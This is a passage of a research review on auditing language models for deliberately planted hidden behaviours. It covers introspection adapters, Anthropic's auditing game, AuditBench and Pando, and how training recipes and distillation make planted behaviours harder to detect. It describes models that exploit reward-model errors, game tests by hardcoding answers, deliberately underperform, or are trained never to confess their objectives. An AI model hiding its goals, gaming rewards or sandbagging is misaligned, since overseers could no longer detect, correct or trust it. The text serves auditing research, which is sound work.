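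On the 100 versions of Qwen3-4B left out of training, answers given with the adapter scored 4.76 for similarity to the true subject, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 without it. A guess based on the models' answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter worked almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data.

The 4,760 versions act as controls for each other, since they share a training recipe but differ in favourite subject. An adapter that detected only the fine-tuning would have given much the same answer for all of them and scored badly. The high score is therefore good evidence that the answers depend on the planted subject, which comparisons with a base model can't show. But every version had a favourite subject, so the experiment doesn't show what the adapter would answer about a model without one. The question also assumes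 that the model has a favourite.

The adapter's skill was also very narrow. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to recover the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and it scored 4.22 on held-out models. On each other's task, the two adapters scored 1.25 and 1.22, hardly better than no adapter. Adapters also failed to learn to name the secret code, getting 0 out of 100 right in each of five base models. The researchers compare this to reading a computer program that prints "yes" only for one scrambled password. A reader can easily see the possible outputs but can't easily find the password. An auditor could thus learn that a model has a hidden tendency to talk about basketball without learning what triggers it.

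Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, got much broader results by training on hundreds of larger models with several kinds of behaviour, including backdoors and harmful role-play. With their adapter, an investigator agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they tested. They also applied an adapter to two models that deliberately underperform. Some form of deliberate underperformance was described in 33.0% of its answers about those models, but also in 15.8% of its answers about AuditBench models that don't underperform. Shenoy and colleagues report that when a model lacks the behaviours used to train the adapter, the adapter tends to describe one of them anyway.

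Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested that adapter on seven planted behaviours and a control model fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers. For a model that replied in French after a trigger, at least 99% of the adapter's descriptions were of an invented behaviour instead. For a model that inserted French phrases when the prompt contained some French, the adapter was right on nearly every prompt. Most of its wrong answers on the control model were also invented behaviours, so an auditor who used only this tool could easily have concluded that this harmless model had a hidden behaviour.

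Kutsyk and Zieliński's own method trains a new adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. Averaged over the eight models, it reduced the share of answers describing invented behaviours from 59% to 29%. The adapter might only be repeating what is in the data, so they also tested the method on the French-replying model at five points in its training. At the first two points, the model had hardly learned to reply in French, and at most 8% of prompts produced a correct description. Once the model had mostly learned to do so, more than half did. The data were the same throughout, so the adapter must also have been responding to the state of the model.

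Without such training, language models are much worse at reading weight changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a model given a one-page summary of the weight change missed most kinds of hidden rule.

### When there is no base model

An auditor may have only the finished model. An older ancestor can sometimes replace the immediate base, as in the test with the original pretrained models. If no ancestor is available, the auditor can still compare outputs. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also amplifies the difference between a suspect model's logits and those of a reference that has received a safety prompt. On AuditBench, amplifying logit differences worked about as well as keeping the first part of the weight change. But this comparison measures the effect of the safety prompt as well as that of fine-tuning, so it is better for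 finding suspicious behaviour than for tracing where it came from.

An auditor can also treat the suspect model as the base, fine-tune copies of it to have known behaviours, train an adapter to describe those behaviours, and then apply the adapter to the original. Shenoy and colleagues tried this with two AuditBench models. With the adapter, 8% and 10% of answers described the hidden behaviour, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was planted after the adapter's training. Without an adapter, none of the models' answers revealed it. False claims are especially common in this arrangement, so the auditor would still need to test each claim against what the model does.

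An auditor who already suspects a particular behaviour can train the model on it and see how readily it appears. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's weights on the suspected behaviour, which brings it out more strongly in models that already have it. The method distinguished model organisms from control models that differed only in the hidden behaviour, a comparison that most work on raw differences lacks. Fine-tuning too many weights made the two groups look alike, presumably because any model can learn the behaviour if enough of its weights can change.

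## Blind audits of models with planted behaviours

Fine-tuning a model on a suspected behaviour only helps an auditor who already has a suspicion. In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants a behaviour, and investigators who don't know what it is examine the model. A grader then compares the investigators' report with the first group's description of the behaviour. An ordinary audit has no such description, so when investigators find nothing wrong, nobody can tell whether they missed something.

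The meaning of an audit score depends on which answers the grader accepts. Suppose a model adds chocolate to recipes because it believes that this earns high scores in training. An investigator could report only the subject (an odd interest in food), the behaviour (adding chocolate to recipes), or the reason for it (the pursuit of high training scores). If every audited model has a planted behaviour, the audit score also can't show how often investigators would report one in a model that has none.

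### Anthropic's auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make when they score a chatbot's answers. One was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents that described all 52 errors as real. This training alone did not make the model exploit the errors. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of them, leaving out the other five.

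The five held-out errors test whether the model has an objective or only 47 separate habits. Adding chocolate to a recipe and urging people to vote are related only because the documents describe reward models as rating both highly. Separate habits would not explain why the model also exploited the five held-out errors, as it did. It also exploited new errors that the researchers described only in the prompt. Marks and colleagues conclude that the model does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. Imitation of the AI systems in the documents could explain why it exploits the errors those systems exploit, but wouldn't easily explain its response to the new ones.

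At first the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers trained it never to say so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams investigated the finished model, with different levels of access to the model and its training data. After an open-ended investigation, the organisers gave each team one of the 52 behaviours and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and list the 52 errors, so noticing odd recipes was not enough.

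Three teams won. Each found the small part of the training data that discusses the errors, and could then read the list of errors or ask the model for it. The team without access to the training data failed. One researcher on the fastest team needed 90 minutes. That team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, searched the sparse-autoencoder features that activated, and found one that responded to the documents about reward models.

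Marks and colleagues found the incriminating documents equally well with an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, using the same sentence as the query. Both the sentence and the documents are about unintended AI behaviour, so a search can connect them without the model's activations. The autoencoder's result therefore doesn't show that it had extracted a secret.

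The autoencoder did better on a harder query. A search for the omelette recipe returned only other recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model errors. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is evidence about the mechanism, but the researchers already knew the answer when they did this follow-up study.

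Four teams are too few to rank methods, and Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The team without data may also have differed from the others in skill. The model was unusual, since real training data may not contain a neat set of documents that explains what went wrong. In a comment on the study, Marks adds that these documents may have made it easier for the model to describe its objective. Of the texts the model generated from an empty prompt, 2.4% contained information about the errors, which Marks regards as an artefact of the training. No team audited a model without the objective, but false alarms matter less under such strict grading, because nobody could list 52 invented errors by luck.

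In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a public version from Llama 3.3 70B. They used the same documents but replaced the later stages with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, scored each by how many of the applicable errors it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring answers to the lowest-scoring ones. The resulting model also exploited held-out errors. A version fine-tuned only on the high-scoring answers generalised worse, so it may have learned something closer to a collection of habits.

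Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation revealed the errors in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about "the assistant" revealed them in 11.4%. Both rates were close to zero in the public version, which had been trained not to confess.

Sheshadri and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active whenever the model exploited an error, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending films. It was also active on the synthetic documents. In the original Llama model, it is active mainly on technical and scientific text. Running the altered model's answers through the original would show whether the feature tracks the objective or just the wording of the answers. The researchers did not hold an auditing game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped a blind team.

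Shenoy and colleagues later applied their introspection adapter to the public model. With the adapter, the model's answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. None of the answers mentioned pursuing high scores, however, so they would have lost under the rules of the original game.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* uses an AI agent instead of the human teams, and 56 models instead of one. There is one model for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

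The researchers planted each behaviour using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. They then provoked the models into confessing and had another model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions. They fine-tuned some models on the rewritten conversations and further demonstrations of the behaviour. They trained others with KTO, which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. All 56 models still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama 3.3 70B.

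The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model being audited and usually has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits up to ten guesses, and the audit succeeds if a classifier marks any of them as describing the planted behaviour. An audit can therefore succeed without the investigator explaining why the model behaves that way or how the network produces the behaviour. Each success rate below comes from 16 audits per model.

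| Additional tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, automated | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, automated | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, automated | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. Prefilling forces the model to begin its answer with given words, such as the opening of a confession. In the automated versions, another language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results. The three best tools therefore need no access to activations.

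Five of the tools use activations: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had not been through KTO, where the agent's average success rate was 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% without any tool. On the KTO models, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and been through KTO, nine of the twelve tools lowered the agent's success rate, and the best tool raised it by only 2.1 points.

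Text completion reached 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups of document-trained models. These models had learned from plain text describing their behaviour, so completing plain text may just reproduce their training documents. This is a valid way to find a planted behaviour, but it might be of little use for a behaviour that arose without such documents.

The researchers scanned 11,060 audit transcripts for unplanned behaviour and found that the model had written the user's next message itself in 20.3% of them. Almost all of these transcripts came from KTO models. An error in the KTO data had put user messages where answers should have been in an average of 11.2% of the training pairs. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Automated text completion reaches 58.0% on the corrected models, so the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues reported for their adapter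 is hard to judge until the adapter is tested on those models too.

### Useful evidence that the agent missed

A full audit takes a lot of resources, so the researchers also scored the tools without the agent. In one test, a judge who knew the planted behaviour read each tool's output and decided whether it would help a blind auditor. Some tools that did well in such tests did not make the agent more successful, which *AuditBench* calls the tool-to-agent gap.

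One reason is that the agent often doesn't use its tools. In two thirds of the audits where text completion was available, the agent didn't use it. Other tools distract it. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these audits it used the questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have.

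The judge also knows the planted behaviour, while the agent does not. One model cheats at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the test cases. One of its sparse-autoencoder features was for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This clue is obvious to someone who knows the behaviour, but the agent missed it and kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

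The same hindsight affects many scores for crosscoders and raw model differences, because the judges already knew the property when they matched features or words to it. Those scores show that a clue was there, but an investigator who had to work out what it meant would probably do worse.

Occasionally a tool greatly improved the agent's results. One document-trained model is sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific legislation. Without a tool, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 audits. Sparse autoencoder features about AI governance raised that to 8, activation oracles to 14, and automated prefilling to 15.

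### What the agent would say about a harmless model

All 56 models have a planted behaviour. The agent's instructions state this and tell it to keep searching even if it is certain it has found the answer. The success rates therefore don't measure how often the agent would find the same faults in a harmless model.

Ten guesses give chance a good deal of room. If each guess had a probability q of matching the planted behaviour by accident, independently of the others, the audit would succeed by accident with probability

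1 − (1 − q)¹⁰.

If q is 5%, an invented figure, this is 40%, higher than the agent's actual success rate without a tool. Accidental matches are plausible for common faults such as flattery, but much less likely for the models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With automated sampling of user messages, the agent identified that behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one such model and 14 of 16 audits of another.

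Researchers could estimate the false-alarm rate without training any new models. A grader could compare the guesses about each model with the 13 behaviours that model doesn't have, much as Szablewski and colleagues gave their judges words from the wrong models. Researchers could also audit the original Llama model.

*Distill to Detect* (2026) uses AuditBench's agent under stricter rules. The agent is told only that the model may have a hidden preference, and the audit succeeds only if the final report names that preference, such as owls or Fanta. Saying that the model seems biased is not enough, so an agent could hardly pass by guessing.

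Comparing a model with an unaltered control can change how the results of a prompting attack are interpreted. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* tested five models that showed a fault, such as sycophancy or laziness, only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answer. The researchers tried ten attacks, five of them based on prefilling, on each model and on a control without the hidden fault. The fault appeared about as often in the controls as in the altered models, so seeing sycophancy after such an attack was not evidence that it had been planted.

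The same researchers also tried their method on the smaller Qwen versions of AuditBench's models, but kept only seven that showed their behaviour clearly enough compared with the original Qwen. If a model barely shows its behaviour, an auditor's failure to find it isn't much evidence against the auditor's tools.

### Pando and the model's own explanations

In AuditBench, the agent can always talk to the model, so it's hard to tell whether a finding came from a tool or from the model's answers. *Pando* controls both sources of information. It consists of 720 small Gemma models, each trained to answer yes or no according to a random decision tree. Each tree uses between one and four of the ten facts in the question. For example, a tree might first check whether oversight is low, then whether logging is off, and then whether the estimated risk is above 70.

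A third of the models learned to add the true reason for their answer, and a third learned to give no reason. The remaining third learned to give a false reason that cites none of the facts in the tree. An agent then sees ten questions with the audited model's answers, plus the output of one method, and writes a rule. A second language model applies that rule to 90 other questions, and the score is the share of the audited model's answers that it predicts correctly.

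| Given besides the ten answers | No reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model's reasons were true, reading them worked best. When they were missing or false, only the gradient and a related attribution method, relevance patching, clearly improved on the answers alone, by about three to five percentage points. The figures are averages over rules that use one to four facts.

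*Pando* also gives a limit on how much any tool can help. Let X be a new question, Y the model's answer to it, D the ten known answers, V the stated reasons and W the tool's output. For an agent that makes the best possible use of its information, the gain in accuracy from W is at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)),

where I is the information that W adds about Y once the agent has everything else. If the stated reasons already reveal the rule, I is zero and even a perfect tool can't improve the score. An interpretability method tested only on models that explain themselves honestly could therefore look useless when it isn't.

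The agents in the experiment could have made better use of the ten answers. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with those answers, without looking inside the model, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three conditions. In the condition with false reasons, its score was about the same as the agents' score with relevance patching. The program had the advantage of knowing that the rules were decision trees, but part of what the agents gained from relevance patching was still available from the answers alone.

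Relevance patching has a clearer advantage at identifying the facts that matter. *Pando* measures this with an F1 score, which penalises both missed facts and irrelevant ones. For models that gave no reasons, the score was 78.4% with relevance patching, 68.0% for the program and 61.6% with only the ten answers.

The researchers also examined why the other methods did so poorly. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens. Which fact it was explained 47% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, so these mostly reflected the question, whereas relevance patching's scores reflected the decision.

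Every model in *Pando* follows a planted rule, but at least six of the ten facts are irrelevant in each one, so the F1 score still penalises false alarms in which an agent names an irrelevant fact. The score measures how well an agent identifies the inputs that matter to the model, and an agent could score perfectly without knowing how the network computes its answer.

### Comparing only the outputs

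If the base model is available, an auditor can also ask both models the same questions and compare their answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,000 prompts from real users, using two methods that need only the models' answers and not their internals. One method has a language model describe how each pair of answers differs, then groups the descriptions and summarises each group. The other passes the answers through a separate model with a sparse autoencoder and finds features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

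Each proposed difference was checked on 500 new prompts. Its frequency is the share of prompts where the described behaviour appears, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts where the behaviour is stronger in the predicted model. In a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. One description of it had a frequency of only 3.4% but an accuracy of 100%. The simpler method also found that the model's answers had become much shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

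Both methods failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken, which were real effects of the fine-tuning but not the planted behaviour. Kempf and colleagues then checked the answers and found that the model had never expressed its assumption in them, so no method could have found it by reading those answers.

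Google DeepMind built an agent that writes its own prompts and can question two models over up to ten rounds. It is instructed to assume the models are identical unless there is strong evidence of a difference. It also missed the assumption about the user's gender, and instead found that the altered Gemma model wrote plain single paragraphs and mentioned being an AI less often.

Google DeepMind measured false alarms by giving the agent two copies of the same model, and the agent rarely reported a difference. This is an easy test because identical copies have no differences caused by fine-tuning. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would test whether the agent mistakes the side effects of fine-tuning for a planted behaviour.

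For other tests, the researchers gave a model a hidden instruction that applied only when a trigger was present. For example, the model had to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words. The agent earned half the points for identifying the trigger and half for identifying the behaviour, so it could get credit for knowing what the model did without knowing when it did it. It was generally better at identifying the behaviour.

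Access to the unaltered model helped most when the change was subtle, such as answers about 10% longer than usual. In one test, the altered model indented Python code differently whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with both models noticed the indentation but not the trigger. An agent with only the altered model reported that the model names nearly all cats and dogs in its stories "Barnaby". The unaltered model probably did this too, so a comparison would have ruled it out as the planted change.

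### Asking models to report planted preferences

Auditors could also ask the model what influences its decisions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this by planting preferences with exact numbers. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat, and gave each one random weights between −100 and 100 for five attributes. Macbeth might like high ceilings and dislike quiet surroundings. Each decision-maker chooses the option with the higher total

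ω₁o₁ + ω₂o₂ + … + ω₅o₅,

where ω is the weight of an attribute and o is the option's value for it. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each decision-maker, but never showed them the weights.

The researchers first measured what the models had learned by estimating the weight each attribute carried in new choices. These estimates correlated with the planted weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute and compared the answers with the learned weights. This avoids marking a model wrong for accurately reporting a preference it had learned imperfectly.

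The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models' reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the same learned weights, so common sense about what people want in a flat can't explain the result. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), so a user could not rely on any single answer.

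Training on correct reports for half of the decision-makers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The reports also became more accurate for new decision-makers whose preferences nobody had planted, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. The second result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's ordinary preferences probably resemble people's, so it could get some answers right through common sense.

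The score measures how well a model can describe the factors behind its choices. It doesn't measure how the model arrives at the description, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to use the weights on these factors and, as a side effect, to state them. A researcher could test this by changing a weight through steering, without further training, and checking whether the model's report changes too.

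Training a model to report on itself can also bias it towards certain kinds of answer. When Shenoy and colleagues added models with harmless role-play behaviours to the adapter's training set, its average rate of correct descriptions on a group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that the harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harmful behaviour. If so, some of its earlier success came from a bias towards reporting harmful behaviour, which helps on a benchmark where every model has an undesirable hidden behaviour.

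## How the way a behaviour is planted changes the result

AuditBench's tools worked better on models that had learned a behaviour from documents than on models that had learned it from conversations. Documents may leave clearer traces, but AuditBench did not match how often the two groups showed their behaviours, and stronger behaviours are easier to find. Two studies from 2026 keep the behaviour the same and vary how researchers plant it. Szablewski and colleagues compare seven training recipes, and Wang and colleagues examine a recipe's other effects on the model.

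### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 models from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights. Besides the preference for Italian food, they planted false beliefs about baking cakes and a habit of bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns to war.

In six of the recipes, the researchers plant the behaviour after the model has been through an ordinary DPO stage. They fine-tune it on demonstrations, synthetic documents or DPO pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh recipe, integrated DPO, changes or adds about 1% to 2.5% of the pairs in the ordinary DPO stage, so the model learns the behaviour along with everything else. A developer who plants a behaviour by accident would probably do it roughly this way.

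To compare the recipes fairly, Szablewski and colleagues matched the behaviour rates within each group of models.

| Behaviour | Original OLMo | Trained OLMo models | Trained Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about cakes | 3.2% | 23.4–30.6% | 28.7–31.7% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2–14.5% | 9.2–14.7% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9–80.5% | 72.2–78.2% |

The standard error of a trained model's rate is between 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points, so most of the differences within a group could be due to chance. The rates match less closely for Italian food, where one OLMo version is 6.2 points above the original model and another is 11.5 points above, so the second has picked up nearly twice as much of the preference.

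The recipes needed very different amounts of training to reach the same behaviour rate, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, differed by up to twentyfold among the Italian-food models. A researcher can therefore match models on behaviour rate or on amount of training, but usually not both.

A second check was for leakage, where a model shows its trained behaviour on unrelated prompts. If a model brings up submarines when asked for a bedtime story, a reader can spot the habit without looking at activations. On 1,000 prompts about other subjects, none of the trained models in the main analysis showed its behaviour more than 1% of the time. An investigator also tried to guess the behaviour from ordinary answers to 20 unrelated requests, an attempt that should fail if nothing leaks. The submarine models trained on documents failed these checks, so Szablewski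 and colleagues left them out of the main results.

To learn what score a method gets when there is nothing to find, they had the judge for each behaviour score models with a different behaviour. For methods that produce lists of words, they fitted a t-distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails) to these scores and used the upper end of its 95% interval as the noise floor. A score below the floor doesn't count as a detection.

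This floor exposes judges that approve words too readily and words that turn up everywhere, but it can't replace a control model. The submarine judge will rarely approve words from a model trained on text about cakes, but the cake judge might well approve words from a model trained on accurate cake recipes. Szablewski and colleagues didn't train a model on accurate recipes.

### Turning activations into words

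In its last step, a language model multiplies its final activation by a matrix U, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same step to an activation h from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(U · norm(h)),

where norm rescales the activation as the model does before its last step, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If "submarine" gets a high probability, the activation points towards that word. The researcher can use h from one model, or the difference between two models' activations on the same text.

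Szablewski and colleagues averaged such differences over 10,000 conversations. The score is the total probability of the words the judge marked as relevant, averaged over the end of the user's message and the first 32 tokens of the answer. They also used the Jacobian lens, a newer version that first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the activation.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations that a researcher inserts into its processing. It answers in sentences instead of words. Szablewski and colleagues ran the altered model and its reference on 20 texts unrelated to the behaviour, inserted the differences between their activations into the oracle, and asked it in ten ways what those differences contained. Investigators who did not know the behaviour each read 250 of the oracle's descriptions and said what they thought fine-tuning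 had changed.

One judge then checked whether an investigator had found the right subject, and another checked whether the investigator had found the specific behaviour. The published accuracy averages the two verdicts, so a method that always found the subject and never the behaviour would score 50%. The accuracy also uses whichever of two layers worked better for that model, and an auditor who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which layer that was.

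### How much the recipe mattered

The scores can differ widely, as they do for the OLMo models that talk about submarines. The last two columns give the logit lens score, first for the difference from an earlier version of OLMo at the last layer, then for the model on its own at the middle layer.

| Recipe | Behaviour rate | Difference | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 3.4% | 0.08% |
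| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 77.5% | 9.5% | 0.05% |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 74.9% | 20.8% | 0.05% |
| Demonstrations, mixed data | 76.6% | 16.2% | 0.02% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 75.2% | 68.7% | 0.02% |

All five models bring up submarines about equally often, but the logit lens makes words about submarines twenty times more probable in one difference than in another. A researcher who tested the logit lens only on the last model would conclude that it works very well.

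The integrated model was the hardest to read in this comparison, although it was trained on far more examples of the behaviour. Its training included roughly 7,000 pairs about submarines, compared with 368 for the unmixed DPO model. With activation oracles and steering, integrated training gave essentially the lowest or second-lowest score for every behaviour and both base models. The logit lens on the Italian-food models was an exception.

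Learning a behaviour together with thousands of unrelated things may spread its traces more thinly. But the integrated submarine model was also trained with a quarter of the learning rate of the later DPO runs and eight times as many pairs per step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing from the effect of these settings. A DPO run on submarine pairs alone, with the integrated model's learning rate and batch size, would help separate them.

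### Students that learn from another model's answers

Integrated training takes about four hours on four H100 processors and requires the original DPO data, which most developers don't publish. Szablewski and colleagues found a less demanding way to make a behaviour hard to read. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's answers. They asked each altered OLMo model questions about its subject and trained a Gemma model on the answers. They also trained OLMo models on the answers of altered Gemma models. Including students whose teachers had only been prompted to show a behaviour, they trained 96 students and analysed 87.

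They stopped training each student when its behaviour rate matched its teacher's. The table gives the average accuracy with activation oracles.

| Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all recipes | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of trained teachers, all recipes | 16.3% |
| Students of teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
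| Students of teachers given DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of teachers with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

Average accuracy was lower for students than for directly trained models, for every behaviour and both base models. A DPO run after the ordinary stage takes about half an hour on one processor, so its students provide a hard test that needs little compute.

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that style may explain the result. Direct fine-tuning uses answers rewritten to include the behaviour. These can sound unnatural, and an interpretability method may detect the odd style. A student model, by contrast, is trained only on answers in its teacher's normal style.

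Dilution is another possible explanation. Every demonstration used for direct training showed the behaviour, but the researchers did not filter the teachers' answers. An Italian-food teacher shows its preference in perhaps one answer in ten, so its students are trained mostly on ordinary answers about food. Training students only on the answers that show the behaviour, while keeping the final rate of the behaviour the same, would test this.

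Students of prompted teachers were easier to read than the other students, so imitation alone doesn't always hide a behaviour. But these students' high scores may reflect leakage, because their teachers had also shown the behaviour on 1.5% to 12.5% of unrelated prompts, and an investigator could identify some of the students' behaviours from ordinary answers.

### Mixed data and the source of the examples

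Minder and colleagues found that mixing even a small amount of ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace of narrow fine-tuning, and they recommended mixing in as much as possible. Szablewski and colleagues mixed the data about the behaviour with an equal amount of unrelated data and found no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, mixing lowered accuracy substantially in two, raised it substantially in two and made little difference in four. Mixed models tended to be harder to read with the logit lens, but many of those results were below the noise floor.

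Among the students, mixing lowered accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on average when the teacher had learned from demonstrations and raised it by 9.8 points when the teacher had learned from documents. It made almost no difference for students of DPO teachers, which were already hard to interpret.

Matching may explain part of the disagreement with Minder and colleagues. In their experiment, mixing weakened the trace but also weakened some models' belief in the false facts. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the mixed and unmixed models behaved alike, which may have restored the trace along with the behaviour. The adjustments were sometimes large. One Italian-food model was trained on 256 pairs of mixed DPO data, while its unmixed counterpart was trained on 2,560 pairs at a tenth of the learning rate, so the two differ in much more than the mixture.

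The source of the examples mattered even when the recipe stayed the same. For the submarine models, Szablewski and colleagues took existing questions and answers about military subjects and used a language model to rewrite the preferred answers. They trained another set of models on questions and answers that the language model had invented. The two sets showed the behaviour at roughly the same rates, but the models trained on invented data were generally harder to read with the logit lens and steering. The order of the recipes from easiest to hardest to read also changed.

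This result may be surprising, since invented data tend to be more uniform. Szablewski and colleagues did not work out which feature of the data made the difference. Until someone does, two laboratories that follow the same recipe can't assume their models are equally hard to audit.

### The model used for comparison

Most of these scores require subtracting another model. Szablewski and colleagues mainly subtracted the common ancestor from before the DPO stage, so the difference includes the effects of ordinary DPO as well as the planted behaviour. They also used a sibling model, made by rerunning the DPO stage on the original preference pairs.

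The sibling is close to a proper control only for an integrated model. If the behaviour was added by a later fine-tuning, comparing the model with the sibling removes most of the effect of ordinary DPO but not the side effects of that fine-tuning. The choice of control matters most for the logit lens.

The logit lens found almost nothing without a reference. At the last layer of the unmixed demonstration model, it gave words about submarines a total probability of 68.7% when applied to the difference, and about 0.001% when applied to the model's own activations. Activation oracles also did better with a reference. On the Italian-food models, their scores were about the same for every recipe when they were given only the altered model, but differed greatly between recipes when they were given the difference. Someone running the experiment without a reference could therefore have concluded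 that the recipe doesn't matter.

Sparse autoencoders did poorly with a reference too. Szablewski and colleagues ranked the features that had increased most in 12 Gemma models on general prompts, and the share of relevant features exceeded the noise floor in only one model. On prompts about military subjects, it exceeded the floor in all five submarine models, but an auditor would already have to suspect the subject to choose such prompts. Without subtraction, even the original Gemma model exceeded the floor on these prompts, so the features it activated were not evidence of planting.

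### Checking what else the training did

Two models can show a behaviour equally often even if one of them has become worse at everything else. Wang and colleagues propose five checks, each comparing the altered model with its base model.

- **Behaviour.** How often does the model show the behaviour when the trigger is present, and how often when only the trigger has changed?
- **Knowledge.** How well does it do on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, and on questions from its own field?
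- **Chat quality.** What score does a judge give its answers on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary requests?
- **Natural reasoning.** Can a judge tell its written solutions to school mathematics problems from those of the base model?
- **Natural activations.** How many of the words decoded from the average activation difference on web text have to do with the fine-tuning?

If the judge identifies the source of a share d of the written solutions, the model's score for natural reasoning is

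min(2(1 − d), 1).

The model scores 1 if the judge has to guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 if the judge is always right.

The check on activations is the same kind of test as Minder and colleagues' activation difference lens, so choosing models that pass the check means choosing models on which the lens fails. This is reasonable if ordinary models leave no such trace, but an auditor should then expect the lens to perform badly on the chosen models.

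The checks showed damage that the behaviour rates did not show. The original OLMo model scored 5.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench. The cake model trained on demonstrations alone scored 5.14, and the one trained on demonstrations mixed with unrelated data scored 3.85, so the mixing made the model worse at ordinary conversation. Szablewski and colleagues later found that about 36% of the dataset they had used for mixing was duplicates, which may have contributed. In the two cake models trained on documents, 23% to 25% of the decoded words related to the fine-tuning, compared with almost none in the other cake models.

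Behaviour rates don't carry over between studies. Wang and colleagues report 71% for the two cake models described earlier, but Szablewski and colleagues measured no more than 34% in any cake model, including repeat runs. The studies presumably used different questions or counted different answers, so a rate is useful mainly for comparing models tested in the same way.

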